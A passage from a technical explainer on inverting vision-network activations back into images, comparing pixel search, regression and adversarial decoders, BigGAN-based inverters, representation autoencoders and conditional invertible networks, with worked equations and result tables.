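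The search, however, has a different purpose. Mahendran and Vedaldi write that they want an image that looks different from the original but has the same activations, so that they can study invariance. Running the search from several random starts can produce several such images, whereas a regression decoder returns only one image. It is therefore misleading to compare the two methods by their scores on either one's objective. On HOG, an older hand-designed description of edge directions, the decoder's pixel error was 0.24 of the average distance between photographs, while the search's was 0.63. Dosovitskiy and Brox say this is to be expected, because only the decoder is trained to minimise that error.

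### When does the decoder pay off?

Dosovitskiy and Brox put the search at 6 seconds per image on a GPU and their decoder at about 5 milliseconds, which is 1,200 times faster. But the decoder has to be trained first. If training takes T seconds, the search s seconds per image and the decoder d seconds, the two have used equal time after

N = T / (s − d)

images. Suppose training takes 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. Then N = 86,400 / (6 − 0.005), or about 14,400 images. To inspect 50 photographs, the search needs five minutes and the decoder a day. For the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, the search needs 83 hours, while the decoder needs its 24 hours of training and then about four minutes.

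The 6 seconds are a rough guide. They seem to come from Mahendran and Vedaldi's timing for HOG, which was 60 seconds on an ordinary processor, with a tenfold speed-up on a GPU. For neural networks, Mahendran and Vedaldi report a few seconds for shallow layers and a few minutes for deep ones on an ordinary processor, and a GPU is at least ten times faster. Deep layers could therefore take longer than 6 seconds, which would favour the decoder. A newer GPU makes little difference to the break-even point if it speeds up training and search equally. Searching from five random starts per photograph would lower the break-even point to 2,880 photographs, but the decoder wouldn't provide the five different images that the searches do.

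The search needs gradients, so it requires the network's weights. If the weights aren't available, the decoder is the only option of the two, however much compute is available. It needs only pairs of images and activations, and it works even on descriptors that have no gradient.

### Inverting a transformer module by module

The break-even point applies to one layer. Following an image through all the layers means repeating the training for each one, which is a serious obstacle with today's large networks. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2026) reduce the training compute by inverting the network in modules. Each inverse module learns to recover the input to one part of the network from its output. Chaining the modules reconstructs the image from a deep layer's activations, and the inverses for the early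 parts are reused for every deeper layer.

The modular approach saves more compute as networks get deeper. Suppose a network has 12 modules and each takes the same compute to invert. Separate decoders for all 12 depths would have to undo 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 modules in total, while the modular approach trains 12 inverses. In this idealised case, it needs less than a sixth of the training compute.

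Rathjens and colleagues applied the method to a Vision Transformer and to the Detection Transformer, which finds and labels objects in a picture. They report that it is significantly more efficient than earlier feature inversion and that people can meaningfully interpret the reconstructed images. Their evidence for the interpretations is qualitative, so it supports using the method as a practical way to look inside these networks more than as a way to rank precisely what each layer keeps.

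Errors can also build up along a chain of inverse modules, a problem that a single decoder avoids. Modules trained on real activations receive reconstructed ones when they run in a chain. If they were trained on squared error, each outputs an average of several possible activations, and that average may not correspond to any image. A simple check is to train one decoder directly from the deepest layer to pixels and compare its images with those from the chain.

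Researchers also still use regression to compare whole networks. *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* trains a lightweight decoder on the frozen activations of several current image encoders, including SigLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and SAM, which outlines objects. It ranks the encoders by how well the decoder can reconstruct the image. Encoders trained on purely visual tasks did consistently better, as did those with a finer grid of positions. A finer grid gives the decoder more numbers to work with, whatever the encoder learned, so a fair comparison of training objectives would hold the size of the feature map constant.

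## Training a decoder with an adversarial loss

A regression decoder blurs whatever the activations leave uncertain. In 2016, a year after publishing their regression decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox kept its general architecture and changed the loss. The new decoder's images still have to stay close to the original photographs, but training also penalises the decoder when a second network can tell its images from real ones, which made the images sharp. Researchers now train decoders for large image encoders such as DINOv2 with nearly the same combination of losses.

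### What each loss repairs

The method uses four networks but trains only two, the generator and the discriminator. AlexNet, the network under study, produces the activations a of a photograph x, and its weights stay fixed. The generator G is the decoder, which turns a into an image. The discriminator D takes an image and a, and outputs the probability that the image is a real photograph. The comparator C is also fixed, and the distance between its activations for two images measures how similar they are. In the main experiments, C was also AlexNet, up to its last feature map.

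For each training photograph, the generator minimises

L = λ_img ‖G(a) − x‖² + λ_feat ‖C(G(a)) − C(x)‖² − λ_adv log D(G(a), a),

which adds up a pixel loss, a feature loss and an adversarial loss, with a weight λ for each. At the same time, the discriminator minimises

−log D(x, a) − log(1 − D(G(a), a)),

so it learns to give real photographs a probability near 1 and generated images a probability near 0.

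Dosovitskiy and Brox left out parts of the loss when inverting AlexNet's first fully connected layer. The pixel loss alone produced blurry images. Adding only the adversarial loss made the images sharp, but they no longer showed the objects in the photograph, because any realistic image that roughly fits the blurry prediction keeps both losses low. The feature loss corrects this. The comparator's activations change little when an edge moves by a few pixels but a lot when a texture disappears, so a slightly misplaced stripe adds less to the loss than a gray patch.

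Without the adversarial loss, the images were very noisy, like those from a pixel search without a smoothness penalty. Leaving out the pixel loss did the least harm. The method still worked well, but the images had artifacts at the borders and training was less stable.

The table gives two errors for each method, as percentages of the average distance between different photographs. The first compares pixels and the second compares activations.

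| Method | Last feature map | First fully connected layer | Second fully connected layer | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Regression decoder of 2015 | 35 / not given | 51 / not given | 56 / not given | 58 / not given |
| Adversarial decoder | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The adversarial decoder is slightly less accurate in pixels than regression and far more accurate than the pixel search. For the first fully connected layer, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained the new generator on the pixel loss alone, which gave a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. With all the losses, the pixel error rose to 55% and the feature error fell to 48%. The increase in pixel error is about 1.5 decibels of PSNR, less than the 3 decibels that perfect realism can require. The feature error is still much higher than the 19% that the pixel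 search reaches.

Some of the improvement in feature error could come from using AlexNet as its own comparator, which trains the decoder on a loss close to the test measure. Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried a comparator trained on unlabeled videos. This gave a feature error of 57%, so most of the improvement remains with an independent comparator. The pixel error was 51%, lower than with AlexNet.

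They also fed reconstructions back into AlexNet and decoded the new activations, repeating this up to 20 times. The adversarial decoder's images barely changed over several rounds, while those from a decoder trained on squared error quickly drifted from the original. This is some evidence that the sharp images keep what AlexNet responds to, but not that they match the photograph, because a decoder that turned every green ball red would also produce stable images.

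### Searching over the generator's input

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, found a second use for the trained generator, in activation maximisation. Instead of searching over pixels for an image that excites a chosen neuron, they searched over the generator's input code y, so that every candidate was an image the generator could draw:

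ŷ = argmax_y [ Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ].

Φ_h is the response of neuron h in the network under study. The generator turns the code into an image, the network processes the image, and backpropagation carries the gradient from the neuron through both networks to the code, which is the only part that changes. A small penalty, with λ = 0.005, discourages large codes. Nguyen and colleagues kept each element of the code between 0 and three standard deviations of that element's values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

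The best codes came from the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Codes from convolutional layers usually produced images with many repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each value in a convolutional layer controls only a small region, so the search has to adjust the regions separately, without information about whether the picture should contain one robin or four. Early layers are easier to invert because the activations come from a real photograph and are already consistent across regions.

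The same search can invert activations if −‖Φ(G(y)) − a‖² replaces the neuron's response. The generator then replaces the hand-designed smoothness penalty. This would avoid training a decoder for every new network, but the generator may not transfer well. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a generator trained on CaffeNet worked well for a network of the same design trained on pictures of places, but the images were worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet50, whose architectures differ more from CaffeNet's.

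With a strong prior, a picture might reflect what the generator tends to produce rather than what activates the neuron. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three classifiers on 2,000 classes each, half of them ordinary ImageNet classes and half altered copies. The copies were cut into quarters and reassembled at random for the first classifier, given swapped colour channels for the second, and blurred for the third. Although the generator was trained only on normal photographs, the images it produced for neurons of the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details.

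This is good evidence that the network can override the prior, at least for changes this large, but it is weaker evidence about subtle details. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and they found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a neuron and how recognisable it was.

The choice of layer can also control how closely a generated image resembles a reference photograph in meaning. In *Semantic Pyramid for Image Generation*, Shocher, Gandelsman and colleagues (2020) did this with a generator trained on a classifier's features at several depths. The same model can turn a line drawing into a realistic image, combine the content of several photographs or redraw an image with a different class label. Inventing plausible details helps with these uses, but someone studying the classifier has to know which details the generator invented.

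### Unstable training, loss weights and ignored noise

Adversarial training is harder than regression because the loss changes while the generator learns, which can cause oscillation. In the example of the red and green ball, suppose that half of the real balls are red and half are green, and that the generator currently makes every ball red. The best possible discriminator compares how common each colour is among real and generated images. It gives a red ball a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 of being real and a green ball a probability of 1, because only real balls are green. The generator can lower its loss by making every ball green. The discriminator's probabilities then swap, and the generator can lower its loss by switching back to red.

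Training could settle if the generator made half of the balls red and half green. The discriminator would then give every ball a probability of 1/2 of being real. But a decoder without random input can't do this, because all the balls have the same activations and it produces the same image for each.

The pixel loss helps because its target is fixed. Dosovitskiy and Brox also paused updates to the discriminator whenever its loss fell below about a tenth of the generator's adversarial loss, because it could otherwise overfit to the training photographs.

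The loss weights are also hard to set. Too little adversarial loss leaves the images blurred or noisy, and too much produces sharp images of the wrong objects. The right balance depends on the sizes of the three losses, which vary with the comparator, the resolution and the stage of training. No single score works for tuning the weights, because PSNR favours the pixel loss and LPIPS favours the feature loss.

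Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that giving the generator random noise as an additional input doesn't make it produce several images from the same activations, because nothing in their loss forces it to use the noise. The pixel and feature losses compare each output with one original, so for any given activations there is always a single output that does at least as well on average as a random mixture.

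Only the adversarial loss can reward variety, and it does so weakly because the training set contains just one photograph for each set of activations. The discriminator would have to learn, from many photographs with similar activations, that the generated colours vary less than the real ones.

### BigGAN with logits as its input

Teterwak and colleagues removed the pixel and feature losses. They started from BigGAN, a large generator from 2018 that makes ImageNet pictures from a class label and a noise vector, and replaced the label with all 1,000 logits of a classifier. The logits include small scores for the other 999 classes, which give information about the image that a label such as "toucan" does not.

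The generator G(z, ε) receives the logits z and a vector ε of 120 random numbers. A linear layer turns the noise into a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 1,536 channels, and four blocks then double its height and width until it reaches 64 by 64 pixels. The logits enter through conditional batch normalisation, which applies the following formula to each channel in many of the generator's layers:

y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean(y)) / sd(y) + β(z).

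The mean and standard deviation cover all positions of the channel and all images in the batch. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation puts every channel on the same scale. Two small networks then compute a new scale γ and a new shift β from the logits. For example, the logits of a meadow photograph can strengthen a channel that contributes grass, while those of a street scene can suppress it. The logits therefore influence every stage of the image's construction, from the coarse layout to the final texture.

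The discriminator gives an image x and logits z the score

D(x, z) = (w₁ + W₂z)ᵀ Ψ(x) = w₁ᵀΨ(x) + (W₂z)ᵀΨ(x).

Ψ is a deep network that summarises the image x as a list of 1,536 numbers. The term w₁ᵀΨ(x) doesn't depend on the logits z and helps to judge whether the image looks real. In the term (W₂z)ᵀΨ(x), the matrix W₂ converts the logits into a list of the same length as Ψ(x), and the product is large when the two lists agree. A realistic photograph of a bus paired with the logits from a toucan image would score well on the first term and badly on the second.

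The discriminator sees real photographs with their own logits and generated images with the logits that produced them. It minimises the average of

max(−1, D(G(z, ε), z)) − min(1, D(x, z)),

while the generator minimises the average of −D(G(z, ε), z). The discriminator gains nothing by pushing a real photograph's score above 1 or a generated image's score below −1, so it concentrates on the cases it still gets wrong.

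To recognise mismatches, the discriminator has to learn roughly which images lead to which logits. It therefore replaces the feature loss without needing a fixed comparator, and there are no loss weights to balance. Adversarial training still has other settings to choose. Teterwak and colleagues updated the discriminator twice for every generator update and gave it a learning rate five times as high as the generator's. They trained on Google's TPU accelerators with batches of 2,048 images, a much larger setup than a single GPU.

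### What the BigGAN inverter recovered

Teterwak and colleagues trained inverters for three classifiers: a standard ResNet152, an adversarially robust ResNet152 and Inception-v3. For comparison, they retrained the 2016 method on the logits of the robust network. Four judges saw 64 photographs, each with two reconstructions, and chose the closer reconstruction.

| Comparison | Share of votes | LPIPS |
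|---|---|---|
| BigGAN inverter against the 2016 method, both on the robust ResNet152 | 87.5% to 12.5% | 0.3138 against 0.3092 |
| Robust against standard ResNet152, both with the BigGAN inverter | 76.5% to 23.5% | 0.3138 against 0.3755 |
| Standard ResNet152 against Inception-v3, both with the BigGAN inverter | 52.7% to 47.3% | 0.3755 against 0.3881 |

The preference for the new inverter is far too large to be chance, although the older method scores slightly better on LPIPS, a distance similar to the one it was trained on. The older method recovered colour and texture well but often lost the shape of the object, so a rabbit became a blur and breeds of dog were hard to tell apart. But the newer system also has a more modern architecture and was trained with much larger batches, so the votes don't show how much the discriminator's design contributed.

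Engstrom and colleagues' pixel search produced better images from robust networks than from standard ones. This could have been because robust networks have better gradients or because their activations contain more information. The BigGAN inverter never uses the classifier's gradients, and its images were still better for the robust network. Robust logits therefore seem to contain more information about the photograph, or at least to contain it in a form that is easier for a decoder to extract.

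A further test passed the reconstructions back through the classifier. Among photographs that had been classified correctly, 54% of the reconstructions kept the class for the robust network and 49.3% for the standard network. Among misclassified photographs, the reconstruction received the same class as the original in 35% of cases for the robust network and 29.9% for the standard one. The test used 500 photographs from 50 classes, so the gap between 54% and 49.3% could be due to chance.

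These rates are low given that the inverter receives the logits, the largest of which identifies the class the network predicted. A perfect inverter would always preserve that class, but about half of the reconstructions of correctly classified photographs changed class, even though people found them similar to the originals. At 64 by 64 pixels, the details that distinguish one dog breed from another may be too small for the generator to reproduce reliably.

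Changing the noise while keeping the logits fixed mostly altered the pose, size, position and small details of shape. The inverter often produced mirror images, with a dog's body on either side of its face, but it didn't flip pictures upside down. This makes sense because the classifiers were trained on mirrored photographs, so nothing in their training required them to distinguish left from right. The images varied more for the standard network than for the robust one.

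The mirror flips are the most convincing invariance in the study because the classifier's training gives a separate reason to expect them. Variation in finer details is weaker evidence, since many samples don't reproduce the predicted class and so may differ because of generator errors. A lack of variation also proves little because, as Teterwak and colleagues note, the inverter may miss subtle invariances if the discriminator hasn't learned to detect that kind of variation.

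They also added the same number to all the logits. This leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so training doesn't push the classifier to store anything in this shared offset. Yet for the robust network, changing the offset mainly affected the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction. To check this on the classifier itself, without the inverter, they brightened photographs and measured how the logits moved. The offset changed systematically with brightness.

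When photographs were rotated by 90 degrees, the inverter reconstructed textures such as undergrowth fairly well but badly distorted animals. Animals in ImageNet are nearly always upright, so either the classifier loses the shape of a sideways animal or the generator can't draw one. Training another decoder on rotated photographs, with the classifier unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations. Unfamiliar pictures don't always cause such failures. The inverter reconstructed small pictures of objects, handwritten digits and clothes from other datasets much better when it used the robust network's logits instead of the standard network's.

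### Decoders for DINOv2 and other frozen encoders

Adversarial decoders have since become part of image generators. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined a frozen image encoder with a trained decoder, a pair they called a representation autoencoder. Their aim was to have a diffusion model generate the encoder's activations and the decoder turn them into a picture. The decoder can also invert the encoder's last layer when it is given the activations of a real photograph.

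The encoder outputs a 16 by 16 grid, with 768 values at each position for the base-size version of DINOv2. That makes 196,608 values, the same number as in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The decoder is a vision transformer that converts each position into a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. As in 2016, its loss combines a pixel loss (now the absolute difference instead of the squared one), a feature loss (LPIPS) and an adversarial loss.

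Zheng and colleagues deal with unstable training and loss weights in several ways. They train the decoder on only the pixel loss and LPIPS for the first 8 of 16 passes through ImageNet, then add the adversarial loss. They start training the discriminator two passes before adding that loss. The discriminator is built on a frozen DINO network, the predecessor of DINOv2. Using this version of DINO made training more stable and kept the decoder from producing patches that the discriminator classifies as real but that don't look real.

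The weight of the adversarial loss adjusts itself during training. If L_rec is the reconstruction loss and L_adv the adversarial loss, the weight is 0.75 times

λ = ‖∇L_rec‖ / (‖∇L_adv‖ + ε),

where the gradients are taken with respect to the output image and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the adversarial gradient is ten times as large as the reconstruction gradient, λ is 0.1. The adversarial loss therefore always pulls on the image about three quarters as hard as the reconstruction loss, whatever their original scales.

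Zheng and colleagues report FID for reconstructions of the ImageNet validation set. The score was 0.49 with DINOv2, 0.53 with SigLIP2, and 0.16 with MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden patches. All three are lower, and therefore better, than the 0.62 of SD-VAE, an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images. The size of the DINOv2 encoder made little difference, while a larger decoder improved the score from 0.58 to 0.49. A small decoder is a sensible first choice because the smallest one needs about a fifth of the larger one's computation per image.

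Reconstructions can have a low FID and still be inaccurate. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the original method's PSNR as only 18.93 decibels, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 11% of the range from black to white. As a set, the images look almost exactly like real photographs, but individual pixels are often wrong. The decoder has no noise input, so it produces one sharp image for each input, with no indication of which details are guesses.

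Singh and colleagues improved accuracy by summing the activations of the encoder's last K layers before decoding. They used a frozen DINOv3-L encoder, a newer and larger model with 24 layers. Du, Xie and colleagues kept the 23-layer version and changed how the decoder trains, in a method called FuseReg (*Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, 2026).

| Input to the decoder | Reported by | PSNR (dB) | FID of reconstructions |
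|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, original method | Singh and colleagues | 18.93 | 0.60 |
| Last 2 layers of DINOv3-L | Singh and colleagues | 19.44 | 0.53 |
| Last 7 layers | Singh and colleagues | 22.57 | 0.29 |
| Last 23 layers | Singh and colleagues | 27.04 | 0.18 |
| Last 23 layers, more training images for the decoder | Singh and colleagues | 29.13 | 0.16 |
| Last 23 layers, FuseReg | Du and colleagues | 27.52 | 0.42 |

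Going from 2 layers to 23 reduces the squared error to about a sixth. This produces better pictures but makes the decoder less useful for studying a particular layer. The sum includes early layers, which still contain much of the fine detail, so a sharp reconstruction doesn't show that the last layer kept that detail. Du and colleagues measured each layer's average contribution to PSNR and found that the five earliest layers contributed most. K = 1 is the better choice for finding out what the last layer kept, even though it scores lower.

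Other methods improve reconstruction by changing the encoder. DINO-Tok, the most accurate in the comparison by Singh and colleagues, reaches 28.54 decibels. These methods are unsuitable for interpretation because the activations no longer come from the original network.

The decoder can also be fragile. With the standard 23-layer decoder, leaving a single early layer out of the average cost up to 3 decibels. Du and colleagues explain this through the decoder's sensitivity. If f is the decoder and a small error δ changes its input, the expected squared change in the image is approximately

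E‖f(a + δ) − f(a)‖² ≈ tr(JᵀJ · E[δδᵀ]),

where the matrix J contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every input value, and tr adds up the diagonal. The same error can thus be harmless or serious depending on its direction. An error of 0.1 along a direction in which the image changes ten times as fast as the input adds 1 to the squared error, while along a direction with a rate of 1 it adds only 0.01. Training on clean activations does nothing to reduce the sensitivity in directions that never occur in the training set.

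Zheng and colleagues made their decoder more tolerant of inexact activations by adding random noise to the activations during training. This matters when activations are edited before decoding or come from another model. The FID of images decoded from a diffusion model's output improved from 4.81 to 4.28, but the FID of ordinary reconstructions worsened from 0.49 to 0.57. The decoder trained without noise is therefore the better choice for inverting unaltered activations.

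FuseReg instead drops each layer with a probability of 95% during training and averages those that remain, always keeping at least one. With 23 layers, fewer than two remain on average, so the decoder mostly trains on one or two at a time. After this training, leaving out an early layer lowers PSNR by less than 0.5 decibels. PSNR on the full average also improves slightly, but FID gets worse. According to Du and colleagues, the same decoder gives coherent reconstructions from all 23 layers, from the last seven or from a single intermediate layer. Researchers could therefore avoid training a separate decoder for every layer, but they would first have to compare the shared decoder with decoders trained on each layer alone, because it may do worse on some layers for reasons unrelated to the information those layers retain.

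## Combining an autoencoder with an invertible network

Adversarial decoders usually produce only one image for each set of activations, because random input can have no effect on the generator's output. In 2020 Rombach and colleagues avoided this with an invertible neural network (INN) that turns random numbers into the latent code of an autoencoder. Because the INN is invertible, different random numbers always give different latent codes, so the method can generate many images for the same activations.

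An INN can't undo a classifier directly, because the classifier discards information. One alternative is to build the classifier from invertible steps. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) does this for every layer before the final projection onto the classes, and shows that a network can classify ImageNet photographs well without discarding information until that projection. But this doesn't help with studying an existing network such as AlexNet. Rombach and colleagues leave the existing network unchanged and supply the missing information separately.

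### From activations to images in four steps

1. Train an autoencoder, with an encoder E and a decoder D, on photographs.
2. Freeze the autoencoder and the network under study. Each training photograph x now provides a pair, the code c = E(x) and the activations z = Φ(x).
3. Train a conditional INN, written t, that turns the code into a remainder v = t(c | z). It is conditional because the activations influence every step of the computation. Training pushes v towards the same Gaussian distribution whatever the activations are, so that v holds only what the activations don't determine.
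4. To invert activations, draw v at random from the Gaussian, run the INN backwards to get c = t⁻¹(v | z), and decode c into an image. A new v gives another image.

The remainder v represents the layer's invariances. For example, if a layer ignores the colour of a ball, the code describes the ball's shape and colour, with the shape coming from the activations and the colour from v.

In most of the experiments, the autoencoder's code has 128 numbers, while a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152. The INN therefore works with 384 times fewer numbers than it would on pixels, which saves a great deal of computation. The INN uses only the activations of the network under study, not its gradients. The encoder is needed only during training.

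### A coupling step by hand

The INN is a chain of 20 blocks. Each block starts with a coupling layer, which splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and changes them in turn:

x₁′ = x₁ · s₁(x₂, h) + b₁(x₂, h)

x₂′ = x₂ · s₂(x₁′, h) + b₂(x₁′, h)

The small neural networks s and b compute a scale and a shift. Another small network, H, summarizes the activations z as h = H(z), which s and b take as an extra input.

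Suppose x₁ is the single number 2, and the networks s and b compute a scale of 3 and a shift of −1 from x₂ and h. The new value is 2 · 3 − 1 = 5. Because x₂ hasn't changed yet, the networks give the same scale and shift on the way back, and (5 + 1) / 3 = 2 recovers x₁. This doesn't require inverting s and b themselves, so they can be as complicated as one likes.

Training also requires the log-determinant, which measures how much a step stretches its input. Here a small change in x₁ becomes three times as large, so the log-determinant is log 3, or about 1.10. If a half contains many numbers, each has its own scale, and the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the absolute scales. This sum takes much less computation than the determinant of an arbitrary 128 by 128 matrix.

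The rest of the block consists of two operations that are easy to undo. A normalisation layer rescales and shifts each number by learned constants, and a fixed random permutation reorders the numbers so that the next block combines different ones.

### Where the loss comes from

The INN should give the true code of each training photograph a high probability, given its activations. The change-of-variables formula turns this aim into a loss. Suppose that the INN stretches by a factor of 3 near some code, so an interval of length 0.01 becomes one of length 0.03. Both intervals contain the same probability, so the density at the code must be three times the density at the corresponding v. In several dimensions, the stretching factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the matrix of derivatives ∇t:

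p(c | z) = p(v) · |det ∇t(c | z)|, where v = t(c | z).

The density p(v) is a standard Gaussian, which for N numbers is (2π)^(−N/2) exp(−½‖v‖²). Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss for one photograph:

ℓ = ½‖v‖² − log|det ∇t(c | z)| + (N/2) log 2π.

The last term is a constant. The first term would be smallest if the INN mapped every code to v = 0, but the scales would then shrink towards 0 and the second term would grow without limit.

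To see where the two balance, suppose one number of the code varies with standard deviation σ among photographs with the same activations, and the INN shifts its mean to 0 and multiplies it by s. Up to a constant, the expected loss is ½s²σ² − log s, which is smallest at s = 1/σ. If σ is 1/3, for example, the best scale is 3. When the INN runs backwards, it divides a random v by 3, which reproduces the standard deviation of 1/3. If the activations determined the number more precisely, the best scale would be larger, and v would have less influence on the image.

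By the same calculation, the best scale is infinite when σ is 0, and the loss can fall forever without the INN learning anything useful. Rombach and colleagues avoid this with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code and draws the code from that distribution, so there is always some spread.

This loss also penalizes an inverter for missing alternatives, which the losses of the adversarial decoders hardly do. If balls are red or green equally often, an inverter that gives red a probability of 99% has an average loss of ½(−log 0.99 − log 0.01) = 2.31, while one that gives each colour 50% has a loss of 0.69. An INN still can't represent the two colours perfectly because it is continuous. As v moves gradually from values that give red to values that give green, the code has to pass through intermediate values. A well-trained INN makes this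 range of v narrow, but it will still occasionally produce an olive ball.

### AlexNet, and the jump at the output

Rombach and colleagues compared their method with the adversarial decoder of Dosovitskiy and Brox on pictures of animals, mostly carnivorous mammals from ImageNet. Their autoencoder has an encoder similar to ResNet-101 and a decoder similar to BigGAN, and its loss combines a perceptual loss, a discriminator and a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard Gaussian. They rebuilt Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder with nearly the same architecture and the same image losses, and gave it an internal code of 4,096 numbers so that a small code wouldn't limit it. This makes the comparison fairer than one with the original 2016 system. The table gives the FID for each layer.

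| AlexNet layer | INN method | Adversarial decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer (conv5) | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer (fc6) | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer (fc7) | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Logits (fc8) | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Output | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The INN's scores have uncertainties of 0.3 to 0.7, so the two methods are about equal at fc6. The INN does moderately better at the logits and far better at the output. In Rombach and colleagues' released code, the last of the five AlexNet layers is the softmax, so the output is the class probabilities.

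Rombach and colleagues say older methods fail because they neglect invariances. That explains the general trend, but it can't fully explain the jump from 36.1 to 352.6, because the softmax discards only a constant shared by all the logits, and taking logarithms recovers the rest.

A better explanation is that the softmax makes the information very hard to read. Logits of 12, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.99995, 0.00005 and 0.000006. If the second logit rises from 2 to 4, a substantial change, its probability rises by only 0.0003. The decoder therefore receives almost the same input for every wolf the classifier recognises confidently, and produces almost the same image. FID penalises both the lack of variety and the unnatural look of these images. The INN receives the same compressed probabilities, but it can spread its samples over more codes, and the autoencoder turns nearly all of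 those into plausible animals.

The samples for the output probabilities vary more than those for the logits, although the two layers contain practically the same information. Variation between samples shows what the INN couldn't extract from the activations, which is at least as much as the network discarded. Giving the INN the logarithms of the probabilities would be an easy fix here, but the problem may be harder to notice in other layers.

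The low FID scores are also weak evidence that the samples reproduce the activations, since an INN that ignored the activations and generated random animals would score about as well. Rombach and colleagues report no direct test of this. The network's invertibility doesn't guarantee it either, because the exact inverse only connects c and v. Anyone who uses the method should therefore measure the feature distance of the samples.

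### An ordinary network in place of the INN

The same three researchers generalised the idea in *Network-to-Network Translation with Conditional Invertible Neural Networks* (2020), which treats inversion as one case of translating between the representations of two existing networks. In an ablation, they kept the autoencoder but replaced the INN with an ordinary fully connected network that predicts the code from the activations. They studied a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a category, and again used images of animals.

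| Layer of the segmentation model | FID with INN | FID with ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 34.0 | 24.2 |
| Middle | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Last | 27.6 | 264.0 |

At the last layer, the ordinary network predicts the mean of the many codes that fit the activations, and *Network-to-Network Translation* describes the resulting image as no longer meaningful. Averaging also produced the olive ball, but here it happens in the code. The INN's samples show that the decoder can draw good animals, but it needs a suitable code.

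The ablation is better evidence of the value of sampling than the AlexNet comparison, because both versions share the same decoder. At the early layer, however, the ordinary network is clearly better, by 34.0 to 24.2. An early layer leaves little to guess, so sampling can help little, and its errors make the images worse. For early layers, it makes sense to try a plain decoder first.

In the paper's published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer wanted the ablation moved into the main text because it shows that the INN is necessary. Another found FID unreliable as the main evidence and asked for measures of whether the translation preserves the right content. That objection applies equally to the AlexNet scores.

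### Measuring invariance, and looking at it

Because the INN separates v from the activations, one can estimate how much of the code each of them controls. Rombach and colleagues define the share of variance explained by the invariances as

E_x′ [ Var_v t⁻¹(v | Φ(x′)) / Var_x,v t⁻¹(v | Φ(x)) ].

The numerator is the variance of the codes when the activations of a photograph x′ stay fixed and only v varies. The denominator is the variance when both the photograph and v vary. The outer average is over photographs. Suppose a code has one number for the size of the ball, with a variance of 3, and one for its colour, with a variance of 1. If the layer determines only the size, v explains 1 / (3 + 1) = 25% of the variance.

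For a ResNet-101, Rombach and colleagues report shares of 11.8% at the input, 7.2% at a convolutional layer, 49.6% at a fully connected stage and 84.8% at the logits. The input figure is a useful check on the method because the input is the photograph itself and has no invariances, so the correct share would be about 0 if the encoder were deterministic. Some of the 11.8% must come from the noise that the encoder adds, and some probably from an INN that doesn't extract everything. The convolutional layer can't contain more information about the photograph than the photograph does, yet its share is lower. Differences of several percentage points therefore mean little, but the rise to 50% and 85% is far too large to come from this kind of error.

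The share also depends on the autoencoder. If the autoencoder described colour with three numbers of equal variance instead of one, v would explain 50% in the example above, even though the layer would be the same. Comparing shares is therefore only meaningful between layers that use the same autoencoder.

FaceNet is a face recognition network that maps pictures of the same person to nearby points. Rombach and colleagues trained an INN for each of several FaceNet layers and drew 250 samples for each of 100 faces. The variance of the samples grew roughly exponentially with depth. Pose varied more in deeper layers, as it should in a network that has to recognise people from any angle. But glasses stayed visible even in the average of the samples at every layer they examined, so FaceNet keeps information about glasses through to the output it uses to compare people. They conclude that FaceNet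 treats glasses as part of a person's identity.

An attribute that survives in a middle layer might have no effect on the final answer, but one that survives in FaceNet's last layer does affect it, because FaceNet's answer is the distance between those activations. The samples don't show how much the glasses contribute to that distance.

To see where an almost invisible adversarial attack takes effect in a classifier, Rombach and colleagues compute v from the clean photograph and its activations. They then compute the activations z* of the attacked photograph and decode t⁻¹(v | z*). Because v stays the same, any difference from the clean reconstruction should come from the attack's effect on the activations.

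In their example, a ResNet-101 labels a Siamese cat correctly but labels the attacked copy a mountain lion. The reconstructions drift towards the mountain lion from layer to layer. A random disturbance, included for comparison, leaves the prediction unchanged. The experiment demonstrates well how to follow an attack through a network. Rombach and colleagues also argue that growing invariance causes the vulnerability, since both increase with depth. Four stages of one network can't establish this, because many other properties also change with depth. The attacked activations may also differ from anything in the INN's training data, in which case the reconstructions partly show how the INN handles unfamiliar input.

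Earlier research suggested that classifiers trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, and that training on stylised pictures, which have altered textures, makes them rely on shape. To test this, Rombach and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the other on stylised ones.

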